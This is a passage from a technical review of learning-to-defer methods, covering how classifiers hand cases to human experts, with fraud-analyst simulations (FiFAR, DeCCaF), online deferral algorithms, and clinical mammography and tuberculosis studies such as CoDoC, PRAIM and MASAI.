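$$\mathbb{1}[h(x) \ne y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) = 0] + \sum_{j=1}^{J} c_j(x, y)\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) = j],$$

where $r(x) = j$ sends the case to expert $j$ and $c_j(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, is the cost of doing so. A natural choice is $c_j = \alpha_j\,\mathbb{1}[m_j \ne y] + \beta_j$, which charges $\alpha_j$ if the expert's answer $m_j$ is wrong and a fee $\beta_j$ for asking at all. With cross-entropy, the surrogate becomes

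$$-\log p_y(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(1 - c_j(x,y)\big) \log p_{\perp j}(x).$$

An expert who is right but costs 0.2 to consult therefore gets a weight of 0.8.

Consistency assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Mao and colleagues prove a bound for the class of models being trained, such as linear models, and for training that stops short of the minimum. If the class can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss and training gets within $\delta$ of it, the expected deferral loss with $J$ experts is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(J+1)\sqrt{\delta}$ above its optimum. If the class can't reach that loss, the bound has extra terms that depend on the limits of the class. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is about 0.03 for one expert and 0.14 for nine, so the guarantee weakens as experts are added.

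This bound doesn't imply realizable consistency, the property that training finds an error-free combination if one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that the earlier consistent losses for several experts all lack this property. They construct a family of losses that has it from functions that stay bounded as an output approaches zero, which rules out the logarithm. For one member of the family, built from $1 - p$, they also prove a bound of the earlier kind.

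### Two analysts, three alerts

None of these guarantees accounts for how many cases an analyst has time to review. Suppose a screening model flags three applications and analysts A and B have time for one each, so a classifier must decide the third. The table gives the expected loss for each choice, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

| Alert | Classifier | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
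| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Analyst A is the best choice for every alert, so a rule that treats alerts separately sends A all three. A greedy rule goes through them in order and gives each to the best decision-maker with time left. It sends alert 1 to A, alert 2 to B and alert 3 to the classifier, for a total of 0.55. The lowest total among the six possible assignments is 0.35, which comes from sending alert 1 to B, alert 2 to A and alert 3 to the classifier. This gives A the alert that A handles worst, because B and the classifier would handle it much worse. Leitão and colleagues argue more generally that an analyst who is better than the rest of the team should decide only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err.

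Setting the fees $\beta_j$ to 0.15 for A and 0.04 for B reproduces this assignment, with alert 1 going to B, alert 2 to A and alert 3 to the classifier. But if A is off sick, the same fees send alerts 1 and 2 to B, who has time for only one. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object to constant fees for this reason in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Because availability changes from day to day, they set the workload limits when the system assigns alerts rather than during training.

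### Fifty simulated analysts

No public dataset records many fraud analysts' decisions on the same alerts, so Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated a team of 50 analysts in *FiFAR*. They started from a public collection of one million synthetic account applications generated from anonymised bank data. About 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent. A screening model flags suspicious applications for review. Its threshold is set so that it flags 5% of the legitimate applications, which results in it catching 57.9% of the fraudulent ones.

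Each simulated analyst starts from the true label and flips it with a probability that depends on the application. Let $z$ be a weighted sum of the application's features and the screening model's score, divided by the length of the weight vector. The analyst's error probabilities are

$$P(\text{false alarm} \mid \text{legitimate}) = \sigma(\beta_0 - \alpha z), \qquad P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fraud}) = \sigma(\beta_1 + \alpha z),$$

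where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Here $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the base error rates, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the errors depend on the application. If both base values are $-1$ and $\alpha = 2$, an application with $z = 0.5$ has a 12% chance of a false alarm if it is legitimate and a 50% chance of a miss if it is fraudulent. With $z = -0.5$ the two percentages swap.

The team has four kinds of analyst. Standard analysts use the model's score and about twelve features. Model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the score, sparse analysts use fewer features, and unfair analysts wrongly reject older customers more often. Alves and colleagues warn that the formula can exaggerate bias because each feature pushes the error probability in only one direction.

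The dataset also divides the applications into batches and limits the number of cases each analyst can take per batch, with a limit of zero for an absent analyst. The loss for a set of decisions is the number of missed frauds plus $\lambda$ times the number of false alarms. The value of $\lambda$ follows from the screening threshold $t$. At the threshold, accepting an application has expected loss $t$ and rejecting it has expected loss $\lambda(1-t)$. Setting these equal gives $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.051$, a missed fraud counts as much as about 19 false alarms.

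Alves and colleagues compared three ways of assigning cases. The simplest ranks each batch by the model's score, rejects the top 5%, assigns the next cases to analysts at random until their time runs out, and accepts the rest. The other two predict each analyst's chance of a false alarm or a miss on each case. One then assigns cases greedily, and the other minimises the predicted cost over the whole batch. The table shows costs for batches of 5,000, with half of each batch open to review and no analysts absent. The screening model alone had a cost of 918.

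| Analysts in the team | Random | Greedy | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard only | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Sparse only | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Model-agreeing only | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Unfair only | 712 | 712 | 682 |

In every capacity setting with the full team, random assignment beat both methods that modelled the analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. Whole-batch assignment did best with the three kinds of analyst whose behaviour is simpler to model. So optimising the assignment helped only when the estimates of the analysts' errors were accurate enough. With the full team, removing half the analysts from each batch raised the cost of whole-batch assignment from 768 to 781.

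The repository for Feedzai's *FiFAR* now recommends an upgraded version of the dataset, published in *Scientific Data*.

### Learning from one answer per alert

The 2024 method, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), needs only one analyst's answer per training alert. It trains a single model that takes the application and the analyst's identity $j$ as inputs and predicts whether that analyst will be right. Each past alert contributes

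$$-\mathbb{1}[m_j = y]\log \sigma\big(g(x, j)\big) - \mathbb{1}[m_j \ne y]\log\big(1 - \sigma(g(x, j))\big),$$

where $j$ is the analyst who happened to review it. If a certain kind of application confuses everybody, the model can learn this from the whole team's answers, and the identity input still lets it learn individual differences. A separate classifier trains on all the alerts, including those that analysts will later receive. Alves and colleagues prefer this to joint training because the classifier may have to decide those alerts itself when analysts are absent.

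In the experiments, a randomly chosen analyst had reviewed each past alert. The estimates can fail if analysts have reviewed different kinds of alerts. For example, if one analyst has seen only easy alerts, the data contain no information about how that analyst handles hard ones. The method also needs the true label of every past alert, but Leitão and colleagues point out that a bank can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. The synthetic data avoid this problem, known as selective labels, because every application comes with its label.

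For each batch, DeCCaF chooses the assignment that maximises the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct decision, while sending every alert to exactly one decision-maker and giving every analyst the agreed number of alerts. Alves and colleagues use a general constraint solver and found no significant gain from running it for more than 60 seconds.

To account for unequal costs, the method multiplies each training case's loss by the cost of getting it wrong, which is 1 for a fraud and $\lambda$ for a legitimate application. This gives the right choice for any single alert, but the published batch objective undervalues assigning a good analyst to alerts that are more likely to be fraud. The objective adds up the reweighted probabilities of error, each of which equals the alert's expected cost divided by its average weight. With $\lambda = 0.057$, that weight is 0.53 for an alert with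 a 50% chance of fraud and 0.10 for one with a 5% chance. Multiplying each probability by the alert's weight before adding them up would correct this.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on teams of nine simulated analysts, with about 2,900 past answers from each analyst. They used six scenarios, varying the share of legitimate applications flagged and the cost ratio, and ran 25 variations of each. The one-vs-all baseline trains a separate model for each analyst and assigns cases greedily. Costs are given per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1.

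| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms equal to one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

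DeCCaF's errors, weighted by severity, totalled 6% to 15% less than one-vs-all's. The advantage was statistically significant in five scenarios. In the remaining scenario, shown in the first row, DeCCaF beat one-vs-all in 52% of the variations and random assignment in 56%. When a missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, neither DeCCaF's nor one-vs-all's estimates ranked the analysts' chances of being right better than random guessing would.

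DeCCaF differs from one-vs-all in both its joint model of the team and its whole-batch assignment. Alves and colleagues credit the gain to the joint model, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The tests also gave the classifier about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so they measure how well the method distributes work but don't show how much of it to automate.

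No real analysts took part in the 2023 or 2024 experiments. In a real team, the method could distort performance reviews, because a skilled analyst who gets the hardest alerts will make more mistakes. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

### Experts who come and go

DeCCaF can handle an absent analyst by setting that analyst's capacity to zero, but its estimates stay fixed until somebody retrains it. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that learns while it works. In each round, it sees a case and the available experts, and either answers the case itself or picks an expert. It then learns only whether that choice was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to find out about the alternatives.

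The measure of success is regret, the system's total cost minus that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ under a further condition on the scores. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though at the $T^{2/3}$ rate halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The result holds even if the experts' accuracy drifts, and the cases may arrive in any order. However, the proof covers only linear scoring rules and assumes that the best such rule reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case. The paper's abstract describes tests on synthetic and real-world datasets and mentions no human participants.

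*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* instead proposes handling change by switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the model is.

Availability also depends on how much work is already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, put the deferred cases in a queue. A language model answers each query with one of $K$ confidence levels, and the system accepts the answer or sends the query to the queue. The costs are $c_e$ for a wrong answer, a fee for each review and a charge for every round a query waits. If answers at confidence level $k$ are right with probability $h_k$, the optimal rule is to defer when

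$$c_e(1 - h_k) > M_t(b),$$

where $M_t(b)$ is the review fee plus the expected future cost of adding one more query to a queue of length $b$. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1. If $M_t(b)$ is 0.15 when the queue is empty, the system defers answers with less than 85% accuracy. If it rises to 0.40 when the queue is long, the bar drops to 60%.

The system has to estimate $h_k$ as it runs, but it observes whether an answer was right only if it defers the query and an expert reaches it. If it uses a simple running average and the first few answers at some level happen to be right, it can stop deferring that level and get no more data to correct the overestimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues instead uses a conservative lower estimate of each accuracy, so it defers more while it has little data. Its regret grows with $\log T$ if no accuracy lies too close to a deferral threshold, and roughly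 with $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

The tests used simulated data and mathematical and medical question sets, with Qwen language models. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared every query before the next round, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower. The method treats experts as always right, so a question set's answer key can stand in for them. This assumption removes the differences between analysts that DeCCaF is designed to exploit.

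The feedback in fraud review doesn't quite match either model. The bank eventually learns whether an accepted application was fraudulent, whoever accepted it, but usually never learns this about a declined one.

The methods described so far use an expert's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the system correct a numerical answer after consulting the expert. For example, a forecaster's temperatures might be 3 degrees too high on average, with a mean squared error of 10 before correcting this bias and 1 after. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4 and consulting the forecaster adds a penalty of 1, using the uncorrected answer gives a total of 11, which is worse than not consulting. Correcting the answer lowers the total to 2, so consulting the forecaster is better than relying on the system's own forecast.

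The system has to consult experts, for a fee, to learn how to correct their answers, and poor early corrections make an expert look worse than they are. When the algorithm decides whether to ask, it therefore allows for the error in a correction it is still learning. It fits a correction for each expert and a shared one for all experts, which helps when new experts join. Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$, provided that errors are bounded, the best corrections and the resulting risks follow fixed models of a known form, and the true outcome becomes known in every round. On four test streams, the method had a lower total loss, including fees, than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged. The abstract mentions no human participants. The theory covers numerical predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to an analyst who accepts or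 rejects an application.

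## Deferring medical images to clinicians

The fraud experiments used simulated analysts. Medical screening offers better data, because screening programmes record each radiologist's decision about each image and often find out later who had the disease. But a hospital usually buys its diagnostic model as a finished product, and regulation, intellectual property or lack of access to the training data may prevent it from changing the model. In that case, it can't train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

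Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed a system for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The system, CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), adds a rejector to a fixed classifier. The rejector's only input for each image is the classifier's confidence score. It either uses the classifier's answer or sends the image to the clinic's usual procedure, where clinicians read it without AI.

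### Choosing which scores to defer

CoDoC learns from past cases that record the model's score $z$, the clinician's decision $m$, and the truth $y$ from a biopsy or laboratory test. Without deferral, the model flags disease whenever $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, called the operating point. CoDoC maximises $\lambda \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{specificity}$, where sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the system flags and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears.

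As in joint training, the best rule compares the two choices separately, here at each score. If $z$ is below $\theta$, the model would clear the patient, so deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician flags the image. This improves sensitivity if the patient is ill and reduces specificity if the patient is healthy. CoDoC should therefore defer when

$$\lambda\, p(z, m = 1 \mid y = 1) > (1 - \lambda)\, p(z, m = 1 \mid y = 0),$$

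where $p(z, m = 1 \mid y = 1)$ measures how common it is, among diseased patients, to have score $z$ and a clinician who flags the image. If $z$ is at or above $\theta$, deferring matters only if the clinician clears the image, and the condition becomes

$$(1 - \lambda)\, p(z, m = 0 \mid y = 0) > \lambda\, p(z, m = 0 \mid y = 1).$$

Suppose a band of scores just below the operating point contains 10% of the patients with cancer and 4% of the healthy ones. If clinicians flagged 60% of those cancers and 15% of those healthy patients, deferring the band raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.6. Suppose also that the lowest scores contain 1% of the cancers and 50% of the healthy patients, and that clinicians flagged 40% and 4% of them. Deferring these raises sensitivity by only 0.4 points and lowers specificity by 2. If sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally,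 CoDoC defers the first band and leaves the second to the model.

CoDoC has to estimate the four distributions from few diseased cases. An earlier approach searched for the score thresholds that worked best on the available data, but with little data many thresholds do equally well. CoDoC first smooths the distributions using kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded case with a small bump centred on its score and adds up the bumps. The smoothed curves cross at definite points, which mark where deferral starts and stops. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two approaches gave nearly identical results on large data sets, but smoothing did better with fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

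### Results on recorded readings

The main test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. Of these, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers assess each mammogram. The second can see the first one's opinion, and a third may arbitrate. Researchers can therefore use the records to compare CoDoC with the first reader alone and with the full double-reading procedure. CoDoC had one setting that favoured sensitivity and another that favoured specificity.

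| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

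Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same cancer detection, and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure matches the drop from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman. The specificities in the last row imply a somewhat smaller reduction in false positives, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, about a fifth.

The statistical tests behind these comparisons were lenient because they required a significant improvement in only one measure and let the other count as "non-inferior" even if it was up to 5 percentage points worse. With double reading and the setting that favours sensitivity, CoDoC's sensitivity was 3.4 points higher and its specificity 1.0 point lower. About 16 in every 1,000 of these women had cancer, so CoDoC would find roughly one more cancer per 2,000 women and raise about 20 more false alarms. A screening programme might accept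 that trade-off.

The same leniency affects the claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

Two American tests checked whether the method transfers. In the first, the mammography model was applied to a population it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy dropped. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the deferral rule on local cases and tested it on 8,981 others, 174 of them with cancer. Compared with the single radiologist who normally reads each image there, CoDoC raised sensitivity from 50.0% to 56.9% or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, depending on the setting, with 55% fewer readings. The second test used another developer's model and 7,074 examinations from New York. CoDoC matched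 the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but only about 30 of these examinations showed cancer, so detecting one more or one fewer would change sensitivity by about 3 percentage points.

The tuberculosis results were mixed. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, where a chest X-ray can determine who should have a genetic sputum test. The study used half of the cases to fit CoDoC and half to test it, with five commercial models and a group of three radiologists. For three of the models, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it required one radiologist reading for every three or four patients. For the two strongest models, it did not significantly improve on the model alone.

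Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two models by fitting CoDoC directly on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even with these advantages, it barely beat the models alone. The radiologists were no doubt right on some images that these models got wrong, but the score gave almost no indication of which ones. This limit applies to every rule that uses only the score. A rejector that also used the image could in principle do better.

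Other systems give the rejector more information. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added information about the model's uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, this method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the ordinary rule, at the same F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are right). *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that stages liver fibrosis from CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early fibrosis, and dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

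CoDoC's evaluation was entirely retrospective. For each deferred image, the researchers looked up the decision a clinician had recorded years before, when reading every image in the ordinary way, so no clinician received a deferred image. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, calls the medical settings hypothetical.

### Decision referral in simulation

A second design was also first tested retrospectively, but a modified form has since gone into clinical use. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call it decision referral. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. Examinations below a lower threshold count as normal, those above an upper threshold count as suspicious, and a radiologist decides those in between without seeing the model's output. Vara, the company that develops the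 model, funded the study.

The data came from German screening sites. The external test set came from two sites that contributed no training data. It contained 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 normal ones, weighted to match the real proportions. The baseline was a single radiologist's decision before the consensus meeting where colleagues discuss suspicious cases. The three settings below show how the thresholds affect the result.

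| Who decides | Examinations correctly cleared by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, clearing more | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Decision referral, clearing less and flagging more | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The model was worse than the average radiologist overall, but the combination of model and radiologists in the main setting was better on both measures. This was possible because the model was more accurate than the radiologists on the examinations it decided, and the radiologists decided the ones that were difficult for it.

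The simulation's results are hard to apply to a clinic for two reasons. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so sensitivity here is the share of those cancers that one reader caught, and the data can't show whether the model would have found cancers that both readers missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists accept every confident classification by the model, including false alarms and missed cancers.

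### Decision referral in German screening

The PRAIM study tested a version of this design in the German screening programme, but left every decision to the radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read each examination. The software marked examinations as "normal" in the worklist if it classified them as free of cancer with high confidence. If it classified an examination as suspicious with high confidence, it displayed an alert with the location of the suspicious region, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject this alert, which was called the safety net.

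The observational study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 119 radiologists. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and an examination went into the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

Because radiologists could choose which viewer to use, the control group received more of the suspicious cases, which was a serious problem. The "normal" mark was visible in the worklist before a radiologist opened an examination, and some radiologists read the marked examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer initially lacked a function for enlarging all four images together.

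Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this statistically. They estimated the probability $e$ that an examination was read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and whether the software had marked it as normal. Overlap weighting gives each examination in the AI group a weight of $1 - e$ and each in the control group a weight of $e$. If a pair used the AI viewer for 80 of 100 examinations marked as normal, those 80 get a weight of 0.2 each and the other 20 get 0.8 each, so each group has a total weight of 16. Pairs who almost always or almost never used the viewer contribute very little.

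| Per 1,000 women | AI group, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more detected cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and a 2.5% lower recall rate, though the recall difference could be due to chance. The adjustment, which a randomised trial wouldn't have needed, matters a great deal because the unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher with AI. Several checks support the adjustment. In one, Eisemann and colleagues applied the same analysis to a placebo intervention, which should show no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a moderate bias.

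Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which don't always develop into invasive cancer. Its detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, with an interval for the relative change of −4.3% to +21.3%. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis, which is detecting and treating cancers that would never have caused harm. They expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

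PRAIM gives less information about workload. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations marked normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal images may be quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group. The often-cited workload reduction of 56.7% comes from a hypothetical calculation in which nobody reads the marked examinations. In that scenario, detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower. It would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations marked normal in the AI group, about one in every 7,700 examinations.

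### Choosing the number of readers in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, and the score determined only whether a second one did. Radiologists also used the software to help detect suspicious areas.

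*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and that the reading workload fell by 44%. Single reading of about 88% of the examinations would produce this reduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

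A higher detection rate doesn't show that women benefit, since the additional cancers detected could be harmless. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening hadn't detected and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The result doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

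Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, so $6.4/(6.4 + 1.55)$ gives 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening raises this ratio even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found after the two-year window, or never.

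Some evidence suggests that many of the additional cancers mattered. Sensitivity increased for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, unlike in PRAIM, where the clear increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than the smallest size category (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

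The results apply to one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of the software, including the one from MASAI, on the same Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. Updating the software therefore also changes which women get a second reader. The two versions gave the top score to similar shares of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), so more than half of these cancers would get only one reader under the Swedish rule.

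The ScreenTrustCAD study instead used the software as an independent reader, whose results the radiologists didn't see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had selected it. Eisemann and colleagues report that replacing one of the two radiologists with the software raised detection by 4% (0% to 9%) and lowered recalls by 4%.

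### Do clinicians decide deferred cases as they did before?

Neither PRAIM nor MASAI let software clear a woman without a radiologist looking at her images, so the evidence for large workload savings from full deferral still comes from simulations. Those simulations assume that a clinician who receives a deferred image would make the same decision as the one on record. A small departure from that assumption could change the results. In the UK data, CoDoC's gain in sensitivity over double reading amounted to about 14 cancers, and it would disappear if readers missed 14 more of the deferred cancers than they had in the records.

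Readers might judge deferred cases differently because they know the model found them difficult, or because they see a different mix of cases. Leibig and colleagues give one reason to expect the mix to have little effect, at least in their design. Decision referral removes both the clearly normal and the clearly suspicious examinations, so cancer is about as common among those that remain as in the whole population. The evidence on how knowing about the deferral affects readers comes mainly from experiments outside medicine.

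Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on data from wildlife conservation. They varied whether people learned that the AI had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. Both affected accuracy, and people did best when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. This makes sense because a system that defers well does so where its own prediction is unreliable and therefore more likely to mislead. A simulation with fixed human answers misses such effects.

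In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues ran an experiment with 196 participants in which a model chose which cases to delegate to them. Delegation improved participants' performance and their satisfaction with the task, whether or not they knew that a model was delegating. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. A good deferral rule picks cases that people tend to get right, so this selection can also explain part of a rise in accuracy on delegated cases.

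The direction of delegation matters too. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–AI Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared an AI that passed image classification tasks to people with people who passed tasks to an AI. The AI working alone outperformed the people, and it improved further when it delegated to them, even to those who performed poorly. People didn't benefit from being able to delegate to the AI. They didn't distrust it, and they sensibly tried to hand over the tasks that were hard for them, but they misjudged which tasks those were.

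A study of chest X-rays found a similar pattern for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared four ways of dividing the work:

| Strategy | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, deferring to a physician if uncertain | 86.9% | 83.5% to 90.3% |
| Model alone | 84.7% | 80.6% to 88.7% |
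| Physician first, deferring to the model if uncertain | 82.4% | 78.1% to 86.2% |
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 76.7% to 85.0% |

The model could decide up to 79% of the cases when it went first. Letting the physician go first gave lower accuracy than the model alone, as one would expect if physicians are often confident about images they get wrong. But the intervals overlap, and deferring to a physician gained only about 2 points over the model alone.

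The best evidence on how practising clinicians respond comes from the PRAIM alerts, although these concern confident predictions and not deferred cases. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts the software displayed, or 48%, whereas the earlier simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive, so following the alerts helped some women. Rejecting the other 1,156 alerts may have spared healthy women further tests, or it may have left cancers undetected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use follow-up data to find out how many of these women were later diagnosed with cancer.

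## Restricting an expert's choice to a prediction set

The radiologists in the German study had to decide for each alert whether to believe the software. Anyone who gets advice from a model has to make the same decision, and people often misjudge it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that avoids this problem. For each case, the system uses a classifier and a calibration set to produce a prediction set, and the expert must choose a label from that set. The expert always makes the final choice but doesn't need to judge when to trust the model, because the system has already removed the labels with low scores.

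Straitouri and colleagues argue that this fits how people decide, because people tend to narrow their options before choosing one. They compare their system to the automatic controls that limit what a pilot can do in normal flight, and accept that an expert may need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. But this exception brings back some of the original problem, because the expert then has to recognise when the model has failed.

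### When a shorter list helps

Removing labels helps an expert only if the true label stays in the set. Suppose an expert working alone picks the true label with probability 0.7 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. If the system removes the label with probability 0.1, and the expert chooses between the other two in the same proportion as before, the chance of a correct answer rises to $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$. The chance is zero when the true label isn't in the set, so overall accuracy is 0.78 times the coverage, and coverage must exceed 0.90 for the expert to benefit. Accuracy is 0.74 at 95% coverage and 0.66 at 85%.

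In this calculation, the break-even coverage is one minus the probability that the expert would have picked one of the removed wrong labels. Removing a label that the expert would never have picked gains nothing. If the system removed all labels but one, coverage would only have to exceed 0.70, but it would equal the classifier's accuracy, and the expert would just repeat the classifier's answer.

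The calculation also assumes that the expert alone is equally accurate whether or not the set contains the true label. If the sets mostly miss the true label in cases the expert would have got wrong anyway, lower coverage is enough to improve accuracy. For example, suppose the expert alone would be right in only 40% of the cases where the set misses the true label, and that in the other cases the removed label would have attracted 10% of the expert's answers. Coverage of 88% then raises accuracy from 0.70 to about 0.72.

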